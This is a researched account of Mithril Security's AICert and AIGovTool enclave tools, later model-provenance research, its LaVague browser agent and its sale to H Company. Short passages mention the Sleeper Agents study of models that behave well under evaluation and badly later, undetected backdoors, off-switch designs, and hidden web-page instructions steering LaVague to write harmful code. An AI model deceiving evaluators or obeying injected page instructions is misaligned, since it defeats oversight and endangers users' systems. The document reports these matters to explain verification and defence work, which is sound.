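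As with BlindLlama, users had to trust Microsoft as the cloud provider. They also had to trust AICert's code, which no outside firm had audited. The documentation told buyers to check some inputs with SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. This makes SHA-1 an awkward choice for a tool meant to catch dishonest developers, who are best placed to prepare such a pair.

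### From shelved product to version 1.0

Mithril created AICert's public repository on 4 July 2023, but by the autumn it had dropped the plan to launch AICert as a product. Huynh blamed a lack of demand, which he attributed to fragmented regulation and low awareness of AI security risks. Developers also had little incentive to certify their models, because certification takes extra work and brings them little benefit unless buyers or regulators start rejecting models without certificates.

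FLI's support revived the project. Millet's *AICert v1.0* announced the release in 2024 and referred readers to the joint article with FLI, dated 23 July. Aguirre and Millet saw signs of future demand in the documentation rules of the EU's AI Act and in a November 2023 US Army request for information about a "bill of materials" for AI models. The term, borrowed from manufacturing, means a list of everything that went into a model.

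The joint article called AICert a proof of concept, and the tool's documentation advised against using it in production, although its version number suggested a finished product. As of May 2025, the repository had 15 GitHub stars, and Mithril had not changed the public code since 25 June 2024, four weeks before the article appeared. The code therefore still lacked the improvements Mithril had promised, such as support for training a model from scratch.

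### AIGovTool

FLI's first project with Mithril was AIGovTool, which the two organisations built in the second half of 2023. It was meant for companies that want to lease a valuable model to a customer who insists on running it on their own machines. Normally the customer can then copy the weights, use the model without limit and keep it after the lease ends.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* calls the model's owner the custodian and the other party the borrower. The borrower starts an enclave that contains AIGovTool's server but no model. The enclave sends an attestation to the custodian's server, as BlindAI did to its users, and the custodian then sends the encrypted model to the enclave.

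The custodian also sets a budget, which in this version is a number of queries. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that some of the budget remains. If none does, it rejects queries until the custodian grants more. The off-switch uses the same check. When the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave gets no approval and stops answering.

This is a sound design for an off-switch because the borrower gains nothing by cutting the connection. But a network fault or the custodian's bankruptcy would also stop a model that a hospital or ministry had paid for. Counting queries is also a poor way to measure use of a language model, since one query might produce a single word and the next a long computer program.

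The demonstration used COVID-Net, the small chest X-ray model from Mithril's earlier examples. AIGovTool was based on BlindAI and so ran only on Intel processors with SGX, which made it too slow for the powerful models that worried FLI. Mithril described BlindAI as "previously audited", but Quarkslab finished that audit in March 2023, before work on AIGovTool began, so the audit did not cover the new metering and off-switch.

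Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledged that certain hardware attacks still needed a remedy. These attacks matter more here than they did for BlindAI because the borrower has the machine in its own building and can attach equipment to it. A borrower who extracted the weights even once could run them elsewhere, where their use could not be metered or shut off.

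### Why FLI backed the work

FLI is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A pause, or any other limit on training, raises the question of how to check that companies are complying. FLI wrote that critics thought such rules either unenforceable or "enforceable only with intrusive surveillance". Secure hardware might address both objections if it let a company prove how much computing it had used without showing inspectors its data or model.

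FLI also worried that a company could pass a safety test with one model and then deploy another without users being able to tell. It suggested that AIGovTool's approach might let the United States lease advanced models to allies without giving up the weights or seeing the allies' data. It hoped that working demonstrations would persuade chipmakers and policymakers to put better security features into future hardware.

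AICert served a related purpose. Aguirre and Millet argued that developers had reasons to under-report how much training went into a model, and that some might train on the safety tests themselves to improve their scores. They cited Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper, in which researchers trained a model to behave well under evaluation and badly later. A complete record of the training data would at least give an auditor something to examine.

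Millet planned to extend AIGovTool to graphics processors by the end of 2024, and later to let several parties jointly own a model and slow it down as well as stop it. But by 2025 the company was working on web agents. Other researchers have pursued the same aims through chip design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that could report how much computing a training run used and where it took place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, each of which would check for a current licence. An attacker could not unlock the chip by breaking a single block, whereas AIGovTool depended on one enclave.

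### Model provenance since AICert

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation, lists AICert among commercial off-the-shelf tools. It describes AICert as "still under development" as of August 2025, which was generous because the public code had not changed in a long time. It also warns against using AICert in production, but this repeats Mithril's own warning and doesn't appear to come from any test by RAND.

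The industry has meanwhile adopted a simpler measure, the digital signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a free tool that lets publishers sign models of any size. NVIDIA now signs every model in its public catalogue this way, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. A signature lets users confirm who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, so it would expose both a publisher name with a missing "h" and an edit by a third party.

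A signature on a model does not show how the publisher made it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, separates claims about a model's integrity from claims about the process and data used to make it. The free signing tool supported only integrity claims, with the other kind planned for later versions. Even with those versions, a publisher could sign a false account of its training, and CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a publisher caught doing so. Mithril meant AICert to make such false accounts impossible.

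Several research groups took up this harder problem in 2026. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) credited AICert with strong protection of the machine's software but criticised it for recording little of what happened during training and for using its own certificate format. In their alternative, which needs no special hardware, a neutral organisation runs the training, records it and signs the result. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, which so far handles only simple classification and regression tasks.

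*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) kept the hardware approach and removed some of AICert's main limits. The system runs on Intel's encrypted virtual machines and NVIDIA's H100 processor, so it doesn't require trust in the cloud provider. It keeps the data confidential and can attest to training from scratch as well as fine-tuning. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, and training programs read them in random order, so the system uses a hash that gives the same result whatever the order. It added less than 11 percent to the time taken by common operations. Like AIGovTool, it doesn't protect against physical tampering with the machine.

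*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does not use enclaves. Its software takes a quick fingerprint of the model at every training step and replays a random sample of steps to check them. If it replays each step with probability p, the chance that it misses all of a developer's k falsified steps is (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 percent, that chance is 99 percent for a single falsified step and less than 1 percent for 500. The fingerprints are meant to make small changes harder to hide.

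Liu and Sharma tested the method on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it slowed training by at most 19 percent. When the developer discloses the training data, a verifier can also ask whether a particular document was left out. This comes closer to Mithril's promise of proving the absence of copyrighted data, although the verifier has to know which documents to ask about. The practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's machine and assumes the developer cannot forge its output.

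None of these systems can determine whether the recorded data is harmless. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) acknowledge that subtle backdoors may escape any check of a model's files, and note that developers still rarely attach verifiable evidence of training to their models. They propose that companies check each outside model before using it and quarantine any that lacks enough evidence. They have not yet tested the idea, but if large buyers adopted such a rule, developers would have a reason to certify their models, which they did not have in 2023.

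## LaVague and the change of business, 2024 to 2026

In early March 2024, while Mithril was still developing AICert, Huynh entered a San Francisco hackathon with a tool that turned plain-English instructions into code that operated a web browser. The tool, which he named LaVague (French for "the wave"), soon became the company's main business. H Company, a much richer Paris startup, then bought Mithril, probably in the second half of 2024. H's chief executive later said that he had wanted Mithril's security expertise and that H's products did not use its web-automation technology.

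### From side project to main business

Huynh wrote in LaVague's launch post that he had wanted to experiment with language models for some time but had been too busy running Mithril. After the hackathon, he published his code and announced it in a tweet. The project reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. After a "(very) short exchange" with his team, Huynh moved Mithril's resources to LaVague.

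Mithril had reason to change direction because, after three years, it still lacked a product that enough customers wanted to buy. Huynh admitted that its work on enclaves had "not borne the fruits we hoped for". The company may also have been short of money, since its planned second funding round seems never to have happened.

The case for LaVague rested on developers' enthusiasm, but they could try it for free, so their enthusiasm did not show that anyone would pay. Huynh planned to keep the main software free and charge large companies for extra features for security, compliance, auditing and heavy use, a model known as open core. He also planned a hosted version so that developers could start without installing anything.

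### How LaVague carries out a task

LaVague used a language model to write scripts for Selenium, a free tool that automates a browser by opening pages, clicking buttons and typing text. Programmers could already write these scripts themselves, but they had to identify each button or text box by its position or label in the page's HTML, the code that describes the page. Writing the scripts by hand is slow, and a small change to the website can break them.

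One example in LaVague's documentation is the objective "Print installation steps for Hugging Face's Diffusers library". Diffusers is a software toolkit for image-generating models. The browser could start on Hugging Face's home page.

LaVague first passes the objective and the current page to its World Model, a language model that returns the next instruction, such as "Click on the link to the documentation".

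The Action Engine then turns this instruction into code. The HTML of a modern page can be very long, so a search step called the retriever first picks out the parts most likely to matter, such as the menu links. A language model uses those parts to write a few lines of Selenium code that click the right link. LaVague runs the code, and the browser opens the documentation.

The new page goes back to the World Model, whose next instructions might be to open the Diffusers section and then its installation page. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the installation steps and can return them to the user.

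The version Huynh launched in March had only the second half of this process, and the user supplied the instructions. He argued at the time that people should reason and plan, and leave the mechanical work to machines. By May 2024, LaVague's code repository also described the World Model, which took over much of the planning. Developers could also replace Selenium with Playwright, a similar tool.

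Mithril called LaVague a "Large Action Model framework", but at launch it relied on other companies' language models. This let a small team build it quickly. Its reliability depended on those models and on how well the retriever chose the HTML, since the model could not click a button that the retriever had left out.

Mistakes also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent cannot recover from an error, it completes a task of n steps with probability

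p^n

At 95 percent accuracy per step, the agent would finish a ten-step task about 60 percent of the time. To finish 95 percent of ten-step tasks, it would need about 99.5 percent accuracy per step. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better.

### Security and privacy

LaVague ran whatever code the language model wrote. Its developers acknowledged on the download page that this was not considered safe and advised people to run the tool in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Without one, faulty code could delete a user's files. An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page to try to make the model write harmful code. LaVague thus had a version of the weakness Huynh had criticised in Jupyter notebooks.

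LaVague's handling of privacy also differed from Mithril's earlier work. LaVague used OpenAI's models by default, according to dev.co, which publishes profiles of open-source projects. The World Model needs the current page as input, so with the default settings an agent working in someone's email or bank account would have sent OpenAI what was on the screen. Mithril had built BlindChat to prevent this kind of exposure. Users who wanted more privacy could connect LaVague to a model on their own computer, though in 2024 such models were usually less capable.

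### The turn to software testing

LaVague later concentrated on software testing. Whenever a company changes its website, it has to check that customers can still log in, search and pay. Many companies automate these checks with Selenium scripts, which someone has to write and maintain. Mithril offered a version called LaVague QA that turned written descriptions of tests into scripts.

Web testing was a more promising use for LaVague than general browsing. Testers already used Selenium and had a budget for the work. They usually test their own company's site, often on a private copy where a wrong click does little harm. Once LaVague had written a script, an engineer could correct it and run it repeatedly without the language model, whose errors would otherwise add up during each run.

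### Plans and results

Huynh set a deadline of three months after launch, or roughly the summer of 2024, for two of LaVague's targets. Mithril met few of its goals, as far as the public evidence shows.

| Plan | Known result |
|---|---|
| 95 percent accuracy on a representative set of web interactions within three months | No known published score |
| An open dataset of web interactions within three months | Community datasets begun under the name BigAction |
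| A hosted service | No evidence of a full launch |
| Paid features for large companies | No known customers or revenue figures |
| A staff of 50 within a year | About 15 in January 2025, by one estimate |

The accuracy target was ambitious, though Huynh did not define it precisely. He probably meant accuracy on single steps, since the dataset was intended to test whether LaVague wrote correct Selenium code. If he meant whole tasks, he was aiming higher than the leading agents managed a year later. In June 2025, Sifted reported that H Company's new model scored 92.2 percent on WebVoyager, a standard test of browser agents, while Google's Project Mariner scored 90.5 percent and OpenAI's Operator 87 percent. The comparison is rough because WebVoyager's tasks were not the ones Huynh had in mind.

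Mithril made more progress on the dataset. It collected usage data from people running LaVague, which it said was meant to help others build better web agents. It published some datasets, but these fell far short of the decentralised collection, representative of the whole web, that Huynh had described.

The staff estimate comes from Motherbase, a startup database, not from the company. H had probably bought Mithril by then, so any new staff may have joined H instead. Even so, Mithril had 15 employees in November 2022.

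### What the GitHub stars show

LaVague was by far Mithril's most popular project on GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. By July 2026 it had about 6,400 stars, and users had made 574 copies of the code to modify or build on. BlindBox had 57 stars. In spring 2025 BlindAI had about 500, while AICert and the second version of BlindLlama had fewer than 20 each.

These figures support Huynh's view that developers found web automation more exciting than enclaves, but they are a poor guide to revenue. Many people who star a project never run it. LaVague's licence let companies use the code commercially without paying, so even heavy use might have earned Mithril nothing.

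The only public count of LaVague's users is much smaller than its number of stars. Mithril made a Chrome extension that let LaVague control the user's own browser, and its page in Google's extension store showed 227 users in March 2026. This probably understates the peak, because Mithril had last updated the extension on 8 August 2024, and developers could use LaVague without it.

The comparison is also unfair to the privacy products. A programmer could try LaVague in minutes, whereas BlindAI and BlindLlama needed particular hardware or cloud services. A hospital or bank that wanted confidential AI would have been more likely to contact the company than star its code. One large contract could have been worth more to Mithril than thousands of stars, though there is no public evidence that it won one.

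### Enclave work alongside LaVague

Mithril continued its earlier business at first. Huynh wrote in the launch post that the enclave work was continuing with partners such as FLI, and the company released AICert 1.0 that summer. In his summer update, Millet wrote that the main priority was making BlindLlama work outside Azure and that this was in final testing. He also promised to announce new contracts during the summer.

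Millet did not mention LaVague in the update, although Huynh had already announced that the company was moving its resources to it. Mithril seems to have presented itself to developers as LaVague, with a separate web address, while keeping the Mithril name for customers and partners interested in security.

The public code suggests that the programmers spent more of their time on LaVague. Mithril did not change the public code of BlindAI or AICert after June 2024, while dev.co lists LaVague's last update as 21 January 2025. Mithril may have done more enclave work in private, since it did not publish everything it built.

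### The sale to H Company

Five founders, four of them former Google DeepMind researchers, set up H Company to build AI agents for businesses. In May 2024 it raised $220 million, more than 150 times Mithril's pre-seed round, from investors including Amazon, Samsung and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Three of the founders left that August, citing "operational differences". H had 35 staff in the third quarter of 2024, according to an investor's note obtained by Sifted (2025), so even a small acquisition would have noticeably increased its workforce.

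Charles Kantor, one of H's two remaining founders and its chief executive at the time, confirmed the purchase in an interview with Sifted in June 2025. Sifted wrote that H had "quietly acquired" Mithril the previous year. Neither company appears to have disclosed the price or whether H paid in cash or shares.

The exact date is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) examined a claim that the deal took place in June 2024, but the page cited as evidence did not mention an acquisition. June also fits poorly with Millet's summer update, which set out plans for 2025 and invited new customers, though H could have bought the company and let it carry on under its own name.

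Dealroom's startup database profile, *H Company*, dates the acquisition to May 2025, which is probably about when the news became public. The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025), a newsletter from around that time, summarised Sifted's first report of the deal. According to the newsletter, H released its first agent, Runner H, after buying Mithril, which would place the deal before Runner H's release in November 2024. This order of events is only modest evidence, because the newsletter also gives the wrong year for Mithril's founding. Together, these accounts point to a sale between the summer and November of 2024.

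### Why H bought Mithril

The newsletter presented the purchase as a way for H to strengthen its work on AI agents, which would make LaVague the obvious attraction. But Kantor told Sifted that H had bought Mithril mainly for security and "for talent in that field", and that the web-automation product "was not our angle". He said H's products did not use that technology.

Kantor had an interest in saying this, because two of the three products he was launching closely resembled Mithril's. It would have been awkward to suggest that a small acquired company had supplied the technology. Of the two products, Surfer H browsed the web on a user's instructions, and Tester H let engineers create automated software tests by describing them in ordinary language.

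His account is still plausible. LaVague's code was free for commercial use, so H could use it without buying the company. The two systems also worked differently. Surfer H relied on Holo-1, an Alibaba model that H had adapted to interpret what appears on the screen, while LaVague's Action Engine wrote code from a page's HTML. But H may have learned from Mithril's experience with web agents without using its code.

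H also needed security expertise, because Runner H connected to services such as Google Drive and Slack, where companies keep confidential files and messages. When H Company (2025) announced its products, it promised "GDPR-first data handling", a reference to the EU's data-protection law. It is not known whether Mithril's former staff worked on this or whether H uses any of Mithril's enclave software.

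If Kantor was right, the buyer was attracted by the work that Huynh thought had been unsuccessful. Huynh may still have been right to change direction. Hiring a team for its knowledge of security is different from paying for its security product, and the sale is not evidence that customers had started to want BlindLlama or AICert.

### After the acquisition

In June 2025, the same month that Kantor explained the deal, H replaced him as chief executive with Gautier Cloix, who had run the French business of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. *After founders flee hot French AI startup* (Jones, 2025) reported that Laurent Sifre, the chief technology officer, was the only one of H's five founders who remained. Sifre had also left by September 2026, according to FW.MEDIA's *POSITIVE se refinance pour poursuivre sa consolidation européenne* (2026). The people who had agreed to buy Mithril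 were therefore no longer there to decide what became of its work.

It is unclear what Huynh, Millet and Bessaa did after the sale. Kantor's remark about talent suggests H wanted at least some of the team, but he named nobody. The Chrome extension still listed Bessaa's LaVague email address in March 2026, but the address may be left over from the extension's last update.

It is also unclear whether Mithril still exists as a separate legal company. Motherbase listed it as active in January 2025, based on signs of activity that could have continued after a sale. Mithril's website was still online in December 2026, but a website can stay up long after a company stops trading.
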